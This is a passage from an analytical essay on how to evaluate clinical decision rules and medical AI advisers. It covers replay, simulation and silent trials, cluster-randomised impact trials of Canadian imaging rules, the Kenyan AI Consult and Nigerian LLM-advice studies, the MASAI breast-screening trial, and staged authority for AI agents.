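*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (Xu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed log for systems that chain several AI tools together. The log would record which tools the system would have used, whether each passed on complete data, which safety rules were triggered, when the system would have called in a person, and how often it disagreed with clinicians. Xu, Bao and colleagues have not yet reported a trial of this design. Disagreement is a poor measure of error, because several treatments may be acceptable and the clinician may be wrong. Experts should therefore judge a sample of cases, including some where the system and the clinician agreed, without knowing which proposal came from the system. The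 system's account should also lack permission to change records, since an instruction not to change them is a weaker safeguard.

Replay's advantage over the other two is that the real outcomes are already known. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation alongside silent trials. This method uses records of past decisions to estimate what would have happened under a different way of deciding. It depends on cases in which staff happened to do what the system would have done, and these become scarce when a task has many steps. If staff matched the system's choice 80% of the time at each of ten steps, only about 107 of 1,000 past cases would match at every step, and those would tend to be the routine ones.

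Expert review can cover some of the remaining cases. *A protocol for retrospective evaluation of potential patient-level harms* describes how a Dutch team will judge the harm patients might have suffered if doctors had followed an algorithm's advice about blood cultures. The team will use the results to decide whether to adopt the algorithm. This is feasible for a single decision, but after ten successive decisions the reviewers would be guessing about a hypothetical patient.

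A simulation can follow the agent through all ten steps, but its results are only as accurate as its model of the hospital. Developers can test that model by entering the actions staff took and checking whether the simulated patients follow the recorded course. This check provides little evidence about actions that staff never take, which are where an agent's mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed. If developers then adjust the agent until it does well in the simulation, its simulation score becomes derivation evidence, like a benchmark score.

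Replay can eliminate weak versions with little effort, simulation can expose failures over long sequences, and a silent run can test the live connection and the first action. Even together, these methods cannot show how a real patient or hospital responds to what the agent does. Learning that requires letting the agent act on a real case, at first with a person approving each action.

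## Testing whether using a rule improves care

In an impact study, unlike in a silent trial, staff see the rule's output and can act on it, so the result depends on their behaviour as well as the rule's accuracy.

*Impact of a Clinical Decision Model for Febrile Children* (de Vos-Kerkhof, Nijman and colleagues, 2015) describes an accurate model that made little difference. Nurses at a Rotterdam hospital used it to estimate a feverish child's risk of pneumonia and of other serious bacterial infections, and to decide whether to start an X-ray or a urine test before the doctor arrived. The researchers randomly assigned 439 children to the model or to usual care. The model's AUC was 0.83 for pneumonia and 0.81 for other infections, and nurses followed its recommendations for 86% of the children, but doctors identified serious infections about equally well in both groups. With the model, fewer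 children had full blood counts (14% versus 22%) and more had urine dipstick tests (71% versus 61%), but children spent just as long in the department.

### Why an accurate rule may not help

Doctors may already decide as well without the rule. In the Rotterdam trial's usual-care group, 12 of the 14 children with pneumonia had an X-ray, compared with 17 of 19 in the model group. The staff were experienced and worked at a university hospital. For every child, they also had the result of a blood test for inflammation, which is one of the model's main inputs. De Vos-Kerkhof and colleagues expect the model to help more in hospitals with less specialised staff, but they did not test this. Only 55 children had a serious infection, so the trial could have missed a moderate improvement in diagnosis.

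Sometimes doctors cannot act on a prediction. In *When impact trials are not feasible*, Janse, Stel and colleagues (2024) note that there may be no effective treatment for the patients a model identifies as high-risk. Even when there is a good treatment, doctors may not know what to do with a probability alone. In *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, Kappen, van Klei and colleagues (2018) describe two studies of a model for nausea and vomiting after surgery. In the first, they randomised 79 anaesthetists in Utrecht, who treated more than 12,000 patients. Those who saw each patient's predicted risk on screen gave more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea. In the second, the team added a recommended treatment to the display and compared the periods before and after the change. Anaesthetists gave more drugs after the change, and fewer patients had nausea.

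Anaesthetists had said in interviews that weighing probabilities took effort, so the recommendation may well have made the difference. But the second study was not randomised, and 34 of its 42 anaesthetists had taken part in the first and received its results, which may have led some of them to change their habits.

A rule can also perform poorly when staff use it on patients unlike those it was developed on. The original nausea model came from patients who stayed in hospital overnight, while the Utrecht trial included day surgery. Kappen's team therefore adapted the model before using it. Among the trial's usual-care patients, the original model had an AUC of 0.62 and the adapted one 0.68. Such a mismatch can cause harm as well as waste. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* warns that doctors may withhold a useful treatment from people whom a model wrongly rates as low-risk.

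Doctors may know and trust a rule but still not follow it, as happened in a Canadian trial of a rule for deciding when to order head scans.

### Choosing whom to randomise

| Design | What researchers compare | Main source of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after | The same hospitals before and after they adopt the rule | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Individually randomised | Patients assigned at random to care with or without the rule | Contamination, when doctors apply what they learned from the rule to control patients |
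| Cluster-randomised | Clinicians or whole hospitals assigned at random | Chance differences between a small number of groups, and selective enrolment by staff who know their group |
| Stepped-wedge | Hospitals that all start without the rule and adopt it at randomly chosen times | Trends over time, because most care with the rule comes late in the study |

The usual reason for randomising clinicians or hospitals instead of patients is to avoid contamination. A doctor who has used the Ottawa ankle rules with some patients cannot forget them when treating control patients. The control patients then get some of the benefit, which makes the rule look less useful than it is. Randomising clinicians reduces the problem, but clinicians in the same department talk to one another, so Cowley and colleagues recommend randomising whole centres.

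The first nausea study had both kinds of difficulty. Each anaesthetist treated a different mix of patients, and 38% of patients in the model group had day surgery, compared with 27% in the usual-care group. Anaesthetists without the model also gave more drugs to patients at higher risk. Kappen and colleagues could not tell whether this was due to skill, contamination or knowing that researchers were watching. They suggest observing every clinician before the trial starts, so that each can be compared with their own earlier practice.

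The risk of contamination depends on how much doctors can learn from the tool and apply to control patients. A doctor can memorise the ankle rules in an hour but cannot work out the output of an AI model with hundreds of inputs, though they may still learn what kinds of patient it flags. Randomising individual patients is therefore easier to justify for a complex AI system than for a short checklist, especially if the software can hide its output for control patients.

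### The statistical cost of randomising hospitals

Patients at the same hospital tend to receive similar care, so each extra patient there adds less information than a patient from somewhere new. The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures this similarity as the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between hospitals. If *m* is the average number of patients per hospital, then

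design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Dividing the number of patients by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of individually randomised patients who would provide the same information.

The trial of the head-scan rule shows how much clustering can reduce the information a trial provides. In *A prospective cluster-randomized trial to implement the Canadian CT Head Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2010), 12 hospitals treated 2,606 eligible patients, or about 217 each, in the year after half of the hospitals adopted the rule. A reasonable guess for the ICC is 0.063, the median from earlier studies of changes in care. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) used that value for a trial of appendicitis rules. The design effect is then 1 + 216 × 0.063, or about 14.6, so the 2,606 patients provide as much information as about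 178 independent ones.

Doubling the number of patients at the same 12 hospitals would raise the effective sample size only to about 184, while doubling the number of hospitals would raise it to about 357. The real trial recovered some of the lost precision by pairing similar hospitals and comparing each with its own previous year. Cowley and colleagues cite four clusters per group as the minimum.

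The assumed ICC can determine whether a result is statistically significant. Sanders and colleagues pooled five trials of rules for suspected appendicitis, one of them cluster-randomised. The risk ratio for an unnecessary operation (the risk with a rule divided by the risk without one) was 0.68, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.43 to 1.08. When they assumed a smaller ICC, the ratio was 0.64 and the interval was 0.41 to 0.98, which just excludes 1, the value for no effect.

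Contamination increases the required sample size much less than cluster randomisation does. De Vos-Kerkhof and colleagues randomised individual children and allowed for a dilution of 10% to 15%, because the same nurses cared for both groups. If contamination reduces the measured effect of a rule by 15%, a trial needs about 1.4 times as many patients. It would have to reduce the effect by about three-quarters before individual randomisation needed as many patients as a cluster trial with a design effect of 14.6. However, a larger sample does not remove the bias. If a contaminated trial finds no difference, researchers cannot tell whether the rule failed or the control group was using it too.

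### What 27 randomised trials measured

Few rules are ever tested in an impact study. Sanders and colleagues searched for randomised trials of diagnostic rules up to September 2016 and found 27, covering 14 conditions.

| Primary outcome | Trials |
|---|---|
| A decision to test, treat or refer | 12 |
| Another process outcome, such as length of stay | 5 |
| Accuracy of a diagnosis or decision | 4 |
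| Whether the decision was appropriate | 3 |
| Patients' health | 3 |

The clearest pooled result comes from five trials on sore throats, in which doctors who used a rule prescribed fewer antibiotics (risk ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). If doctors would otherwise prescribe for 50 of 100 patients, that means about seven fewer prescriptions, though the true reduction could be close to zero. One of the five trials also measured symptoms, which typically lasted four days with the rule and five without it. Rules for chest pain also did well in three trials with a low risk of bias. Doctors using them safely sent more patients home within six hours in one trial, admitted fewer to hospital in another and ordered fewer heart tests in the third.

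In three trials, including the Rotterdam one, rules for children with possible serious bacterial infections did not improve the process of care overall. Sanders and colleagues rated 20 of the 27 trials as having a high or unclear risk of bias in at least three of six areas. Doctors nearly always knew which group they were in. This could affect their decisions, which were often the main outcome.

Measuring decisions is cheaper than measuring health, but it is a poor substitute. Sanders and colleagues cite an analysis of diagnostic trials in which effects on later tests and treatments did not correlate with effects on patients. In the first nausea study, for example, drug use rose but nausea did not fall. A rule meant to reduce testing does not need to make patients healthier, but researchers still have to check that it does not harm them. One trial checked this for a set of bedside tests,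 including a prediction rule, for blood clots in the lung. Staff ruled out a clot without a lung scan in 34% of patients, and the difference in later clots was −0.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4.1 to 2.9). A large increase in harm is therefore unlikely, but the interval includes a rise of nearly three clots per 100 patients.

The two randomised trials of the Ottawa ankle rules show that a rule's effect depends on its place in the routine. In a French trial, researchers randomised hospitals and encouraged doctors at some of them to use the rules when examining patients. Those doctors requested X-rays for 76% of patients, compared with 99% at the other hospitals. In a Canadian trial, staff applied the rules when patients arrived. Patients with a positive result went straight to X-ray, and the others waited for the usual assessment. The average stay was 6.7 minutes shorter, but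 the 95% confidence interval ran from 20.9 minutes shorter to 7.4 minutes longer, and the number of X-ray requests did not change.

A likely reason is that the Canadian procedure could speed up care only for patients who needed an X-ray anyway. Those with a negative result still saw a doctor, who could order one. An AI developer should therefore test a system at the point in the routine where people will use it. The French result needs caution because doctors later found fractures in three patients who had gone without an X-ray, all at hospitals using the rules. Nobody contacted the patients afterwards, so there may have been other missed fractures.

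Researchers can also separate a rule's actual impact from its potential impact, which is what would have happened if doctors had always followed it. In a Swiss trial of a laboratory score for feverish children, doctors prescribed antibiotics for about 42% of children in both groups. Strictly following the score would have reduced that to 31%. In one of the chest pain trials, doctors ordered heart tests for 19 of the 66 patients rated low-risk by the rule, and none of the 19 had a major heart problem during follow-up. Following the rule would have raised early discharges from 40% to 53%.

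Potential impact equals the benefit of letting software decide only if the doctors' overrides prevented no harm. Finding no heart problems in 19 patients doesn't establish this, because the true rate could still be about 15%.

### Two rules in the same emergency departments

Ian Stiell's group, which had developed the ankle rules, tested two more rules at 12 Canadian hospitals in the early 2000s. The Canadian C-spine rule identifies which alert patients with a possible neck injury need imaging, and the Canadian CT head rule identifies which patients with a minor head injury need a head scan. Both had been highly sensitive in validation.

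In each trial, the researchers randomly chose six hospitals to adopt the rule. Doctors there agreed to a policy of following it, attended a one-hour session and received pocket cards. To order imaging, they had to tick the rule's criteria on the request form or give a reason for overriding it. *Implementation of the Canadian C-Spine Rule* (Stiell, Clement and colleagues, 2009) reports the results for the neck rule.

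| Share of patients imaged | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Neck rule, adopting hospitals | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| Neck rule, control hospitals | 52.8% | 58.9% |
| Head rule, adopting hospitals | 62.8% | 76.2% |
| Head rule, control hospitals | 67.5% | 74.1% |

Imaging for neck injuries fell at all six adopting hospitals and rose at all six control hospitals. The adopting hospitals started with higher rates, so chance might have brought the two groups closer together, but it would not have made them swap places. The difference remained a year after the researchers withdrew the reminders and other measures, when the rates were 53.1% at the adopting hospitals and 61.7% at the control hospitals. In the head-injury trial, scans increased in both groups, and the increases did not differ significantly (p = 0.16). Neither trial found a missed injury.

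Both conclusions depended on the control hospitals. Without them, the neck rule would have appeared to reduce imaging by about 8 percentage points, but the reduction relative to the change at control hospitals was 14.5 points. A before-and-after study would have linked the head rule to a 13-point rise in scanning, although scanning also rose about half that much at hospitals that had not adopted the rule.

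Stiell and colleagues say it is unclear why such similar programmes had such different results. Their possible explanations for the head rule include easier access to scanners, crowded departments where a scan seemed the fastest way to send someone home, a general rise in scanning and a programme that was too weak. Doctors interpreted the two rules correctly about equally often, in 82.9% of cases for the neck and 82.5% for the head, so misunderstanding is not a good explanation. They overrode the head rule more often, ordering imaging after reading it as negative in 141 of 909 cases on the completed forms, compared with 40 of 1,672 for the neck rule. But even without those 141 scans, the adopting hospitals would have scanned 67% of patients, more than in the year before.

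The starting rate of scanning may matter most. The validation study had suggested that the head rule could safely reduce scanning to 62.4%. The researchers had planned for a starting rate of 80%, but the adopting hospitals were already at 62.8%. Seven of the 12 hospitals had helped to develop or validate the rule, so their doctors may have changed their habits before the trial began. A second randomised trial also started from a low rate. According to *Effectiveness of implementation strategies for increasing clinicians' use of five validated imaging decision rules*, scanning went from 41.5% to 39.8% with reminders and feedback, and from 42.9% to 42.7% without them.

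*Understanding the Canadian adult CT head rule trial* (Curran, Brehaut and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with eight doctors from four of the adopting hospitals. Seven called the evidence for the rule strong, but they also described pressure to move patients through quickly, scanners available day and night, anxious patients who wanted a scan, and difficulty remembering all the criteria. Eight volunteers out of 150 doctors cannot show how common these reasons were. Wallace and colleagues add that doctors may trust a rule less when the suspected condition is serious. That cannot be the whole explanation, because doctors followed the neck rule even though a missed neck fracture can paralyse someone.

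These trials show that AI developers can't assume success with one task will carry over to another. The hospitals, the research team and the training were essentially the same, but only one of the two rules reduced imaging. Measuring current practice first would also have shown that the head rule had little room to improve it.

### Deciding which rules deserve a trial

Kappen and colleagues are right that it is "simply impossible" to run a large cluster-randomised trial of every published prediction model, but most models do not need one because cheaper studies can eliminate many of them first.

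Decision-analytic modelling is one option. It combines a rule's accuracy with evidence about the treatment and assumptions about how people will respond. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 patients would develop a complication without treatment, and that a drug prevents 30% of complications. Doctors already treat 60 of those 100 patients, and a rule would identify those 60 and 20 of the other 40. If doctors always followed the rule, complications would fall from 82 to 76 per 1,000. A trial would need about 32,000 patients in each group to detect that difference with 80% power, before any allowance for clustering. If doctors acted on only half of the extra warnings, it would need about 129,000 per group. The developer would do better to look for a more effective treatment, or for hospitals where doctors miss more cases.

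Such a calculation is more useful for rejecting a rule than for approving one. If a rule offers little benefit even under generous assumptions, a trial would probably be wasted. A promising result is much weaker evidence, because it depends on guesses about behaviour. Before the first nausea study, there was good evidence that the drugs worked. Anaesthetists in the study did prescribe more of them, but patients were no better off.

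Researchers can also use existing records to count how many decisions a rule would change, since there is little reason to run a trial if it would change almost none. Janse and colleagues describe a British study of 39,476 people with kidney disease that compared a risk equation with the national guideline for deciding who should see a specialist. Using the equation instead of the guideline would have added 3,483 referrals and removed 2,386. The two methods disagreed often enough to make a trial informative, but these counts don't show which referrals were better.

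A small pilot can then test whether staff will use the tool. Wallace and colleagues describe a chest pain study in which doctors first practised with the rule in a simulation and wanted an extra ECG finding added. The researchers agreed, and collected the data needed to check both versions. A pilot is usually too small to measure rare harms or health benefits, but if staff ignore the tool or their decisions stay the same, the developer can fix the problem or stop before paying for a full trial.

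For systems that pass these checks, cost is a weaker reason not to run a trial. Budget cuts forced Stiell's group to stop measuring patient satisfaction, length of stay and costs in the neck trial, but they could still count scans and missed injuries from hospital records. A stepped-wedge design can make use of a rollout that will happen anyway. *Pragmatic Strategy Empowering Paramedics to Assess Low-Risk Trauma Patients* (Vaillancourt, Charette and colleagues, 2020) describes a planned trial of this kind for paramedics using the neck rule. A company that intends to install an AI system in 20 hospitals over a year could choose the order at random and compare outcomes as each hospital joins.

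## What trials of AI advisers have found

Two studies have tested AI Consult, an AI adviser used in Kenyan primary care. One examined clinicians' errors, and the other was a randomised trial of patients' outcomes. The system belongs to Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide most of the care there.

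AI Consult runs inside the electronic record. When a clinician finishes a field such as the diagnosis, it sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI. A green signal means no concerns, a yellow one offers optional advice, and a red one opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician still makes every decision. In an earlier version, clinicians had to click a button to get advice, and they did so in only about 60% of visits.

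### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without AI Consult in 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. Independent physicians read visit records and marked errors.

| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 11.3 |
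| Tests ordered | 10% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that the physicians found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without AI Consult and a treatment error in more than half. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients whose clinicians lacked the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had it. Chance could explain that difference. Most of the recorded errors evidently did not keep patients ill, at least in the short term, so even a large drop in errors might barely change how many recover.

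The physicians were also judging what clinicians wrote down, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where a clinician who asks a question but does not record the answer appears to have made an error. Over the study, the share of visits that initially triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians were improving, though some may only have learned which gaps in the record trigger an alert.

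The team, which included OpenAI employees, also had language models grade the visits. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades. A developer who relied only on GPT-4.1's grades would have reported a much larger benefit than physicians found in the same kind of record.

### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a cluster-randomised trial of an almost identical version of AI Consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Neither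 the staff who made follow-up calls nor the family physicians who judged each reported event knew which group a patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The crude odds ratio was 1.08, which slightly favoured care without the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, it was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favoured the tool.

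The reversal probably arose because the clinics supplied different shares of the two groups. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the AI group but only 9% of the control group, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. If treatment fails more often at the clinics that supplied more of the AI group, the crude totals will make the tool look worse than it is. An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

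| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 75 failures in 3,000 (2.5%) | 30 in 1,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 failures in 1,000 (1.2%) | 45 in 3,000 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 87 failures in 4,000 (2.2%) | 75 in 4,000 (1.9%) |

In the example, patients do better with AI at each clinic but worse overall, because three-quarters of the AI group attended the clinic with more failures. In the real trial, the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI Consult. This fits the same explanation, but the support is weaker than it appears because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. The model also allows for differences between officers, so a few busy officers whose patients did badly affect its results less than they affect the crude totals.

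The adjusted result is the fairer comparison, but it depends on a model fitted to 196 failures among the patients of 103 officers, about two per officer. Randomising officers separately within each clinic would have made the groups more alike from the start and left less for the model to correct.

### How large the trial needed to be

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. They attribute its limited precision partly to a lower event rate than expected, but the control group's rate matched the planned 2%, and it was the assumed size of the benefit that was optimistic.

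Suppose the tool would really cut failures by a quarter, from 2.0% to 1.5%. The usual formula for the number of patients needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The formula gives about 10,800 patients per group. The team had assumed a design effect of 1.5 to allow for clustering, which raises the number to about 16,200. The trial had about 4,700 patients per group, which gave it about a one-in-three chance of detecting a benefit of that size.

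The trial therefore neither shows a benefit nor excludes a modest one. Its estimate of the effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The result is evidence against the halving of failures the team had hoped for, because that would be an odds ratio of about 0.5, which is just outside the confidence interval.

A rough calculation before the trial could have shown that a halving was unlikely. If diagnostic errors cause half of all treatment failures and AI Consult prevents 16% of those errors, as in the earlier study, failures would fall by only 8%, from 2.0% to 1.84%. Detecting that would take about 115,000 patients per group, even without clustering. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have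 conditions that clear up on their own, so better reasoning may change few outcomes.

Enrolling higher-risk patients, who have more to gain, would make a trial much more practical. If treatment failed in 10% of them, detecting the same one-quarter reduction in failures would take about 2,000 patients per arm, before adjusting for clustering. The result would apply only to similar patients, but mistakes matter most for them.

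Other features of the trial could have hidden a benefit. Penda already had regular audits and feedback. Officers in the control group may also have learned from the earlier version of AI Consult, which Penda had used since February 2024, and they shared clinics with officers who had the new version.

### Better plans and advice that clinicians half followed

Physicians rated the records of 2,000 visits in the trial. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes and 1.71 times for the treatment plan. The randomised trial confirmed the earlier finding that records improve.

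Specific treatments changed much less. Officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, and there was no clear difference in the treatment of high blood pressure or the diagnosis of malnutrition. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed effects. Spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15 per patient, more than the $0.04 it cost to run the model, but this result comes from an unplanned analysis that leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the software.

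An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral and 4.2% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

If the panel was right, getting officers to act on good advice could do more for patients than a better model would. During the earlier study, Penda encouraged clinicians to use the tool, and the tool's effect on errors grew after that campaign began. The randomised trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it measured the tool as officers would ordinarily use it. But these figures do not show that full compliance would be safe. About one red alert in 24 was at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate,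 which would matter far more in a system that acted without approval. The panel also worked from records, while the officer had seen the patient and may have had unrecorded reasons for a decision.

### A check against physicians who saw the same patients

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) addressed that last problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers saw 660 patients between them. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and then revised the plan. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which one the model had influenced. The researchers also arranged laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia in patients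 with relevant symptoms.

After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower for the revised plans, a difference that chance could easily explain. The revised plans left out a needed medicine slightly less often but included more tests that the physicians considered useless.

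The laboratory results were no more encouraging. After reading the advice, workers added 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. That yield of about 4% compares with 11% when the researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms, so the advice was not directing tests to the patients most likely to test positive. Of 15 added urine tests, one was positive. Workers also avoided 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but dropped one that would have been positive. Treatment for the three conditions became no more accurate.

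Academic physicians who read the notes for 59 of the patients reached a much more favourable conclusion.

| Share of plans with an error, same 59 patients | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians reading the notes | 63% | 48% |
| On-site physicians who had examined the patients | 93% | 90% |

Abaluck and colleagues chose these patients because their plans had seemed especially harmful or had changed a lot, so the error rates do not apply to everyone. The disagreement still matters because both groups judged the same plans. Much of it concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, where the academics placed more value on the extra care. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risks, but the on-site physicians may have known that a patient would not keep up the treatment. Either way, a study that used only the academics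 would have reported a clear success.

The Nigerian study also tested whether people filter out bad advice. The model suggested 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had no clear effect. Workers followed 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the unhelpful ones, so their approval was almost no safeguard against bad advice. These counts depend on classifications by another language model, GPT-5, and on the physician's plan being correct, which it will not always have been.

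The Kenyan panel's approval of 92% of red alerts is not directly comparable with the much worse Nigerian figure, because red alerts cover only the most serious concerns, while the Nigerian model commented on everything. The Kenyan reviewers also judged the advice from records instead of comparing it with a separate examination of the patient. A record that omits a symptom can mislead the model and the reviewer in the same way. Poor notes explain only part of the Nigerian result, because when the researchers gave the model the physicians' own observations, it still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

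The health workers' plans did not affect any patient's care, so the study could not measure health outcomes. The workers might also have considered the advice more carefully if it had had real consequences.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest result for an AI adviser on a measure close to patients' health comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that measured *interval cancers*. These are breast cancers diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next round. They tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, so a good programme should have few of them.

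*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, AI software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. This reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

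| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), the source of the cancer counts, describes a 12% reduction. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the true rate could be 18% higher with AI. The researchers set out to show that it was no more than 20% higher, and the trial narrowly met that goal. Programmes short of radiologists can therefore save a lot of reading time and be reasonably confident that they are not missing many more cancers.

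The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret, because finding extra tumours raises it even if those tumours would never have caused harm. If the software had found its 76 extra cancers but prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to 78.4%, about two-thirds of the reported gain.

The AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group 355, a gap that chance alone would seldom produce between randomised groups of equal size. The software may have found some tumours years before they would have caused symptoms, which could save lives, or it may have found some that would never have caused symptoms. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, favours the first explanation because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next screening round should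 help show which explanation is right, because fewer cancers should turn up in the AI group if the software mainly found them earlier.

MASAI differed from the Kenyan trial in ways that probably helped. Reading a mammogram is a narrow task, and two years of follow-up reveal many of the mistakes. Reducing the work also didn't require persuading anyone, because the software determined how many radiologists would read each image. But the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. Many Swedish regions have already begun using AI in screening. England is running a larger trial first, which will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

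AI can also help by identifying patients for an effective test. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) describes the ScreenTrustMRI trial of women whom AI rated as high-risk despite a clear mammogram. "Early detection failure" was less than a fifth as common among those who had an additional MRI scan. This is good evidence for scanning the women whom AI selects, but it does not show whether AI selects them better than a simpler method, such as choosing women with dense breast tissue.

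### Why most published trials are positive

Disappointing results like those from Kenya and Nigeria are unusual in published trials. Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024), in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found 86 trials published from 2018 to late 2023, of which 70 (81%) had a favourable main result. The trials were generally small (median 359 patients), and 63% took place at a single centre. The review predates most trials of language models, so it is now mainly useful as history.

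More than half of the trials had a main outcome related to detection or diagnostic accuracy. These trials succeeded less often (35 of 46) than those that measured the management of care, such as time with blood sugar in the target range (17 of 18). The large share of trials with diagnostic outcomes, which might seem easier to improve, therefore does not fully explain the high success rate.

Selective publication could also explain part of this. If 50 of 100 trials succeed, and researchers publish 40 of the successes but only 10 of the failures, 80% of published trials will be positive. Han and colleagues cite an earlier review that found 627 registered trials of AI health technologies and could readily match only nine to a publication. Many of the others were probably unfinished, so the publication rate for finished trials must be higher than 1%, but nobody knows how many of the others failed.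 A buyer should ask a vendor for a list of every trial it has registered or started, including those it stopped early.

### Which intermediate measures have predicted outcomes

No intermediate measure in these studies has reliably predicted better health. Users' opinions have been the least reliable. Every clinician who answered the survey in the first Kenyan study said AI Consult had improved their care, and the Nigerian health workers were almost as positive, yet neither tool has a proven benefit for patients. High satisfaction suggests that people will keep using a system, but it should not count as evidence that the system works.

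Physicians' ratings of written plans are more informative but still unreliable. In Nigeria, the improvement in ratings mostly disappeared when the raters had examined the patients themselves. In Kenya, the ratings improved and the adjusted outcome also leaned towards improvement, so a larger trial might yet show that the outcome improves too. For now, a developer could reasonably stop a project if ratings of its plans get worse, but should not expand one just because they improve.

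A higher detection count is useful only if the additional findings matter. Han and colleagues cite a review of 21 colonoscopy trials in which AI helped doctors find more polyps but did not significantly increase detection of advanced adenomas, the growths most likely to become cancer. The number of interval cancers in MASAI is a better measure because it counts cancers that screening missed, and flagging more harmless tumours does not lower it. But the trial has not measured deaths from breast cancer.

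A developer that cannot yet afford an outcome trial should therefore choose a measure that depends on the patient's actual condition. The Nigerian design is a practical model for testing an AI adviser, since a few hundred patients, a second examination and inexpensive laboratory tests were enough to cast doubt on an apparently good result. If the system passes such a check, the developer can run an outcome trial among the patients most likely to come to harm under current care, large enough to detect a benefit that the earlier results make plausible.

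## Giving an AI agent authority in steps

In the Kenyan and Nigerian studies, a clinician or health worker could ignore the AI's advice. An agentic system takes the action itself, and developers who want to remove human approval often propose doing so in stages. Utah has been testing this approach since January 2026, when it let software from the company Doctronic start renewing prescriptions.

Neither state nor federal law allows software to do this. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules while a company tests a product. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene.

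### What the software may do

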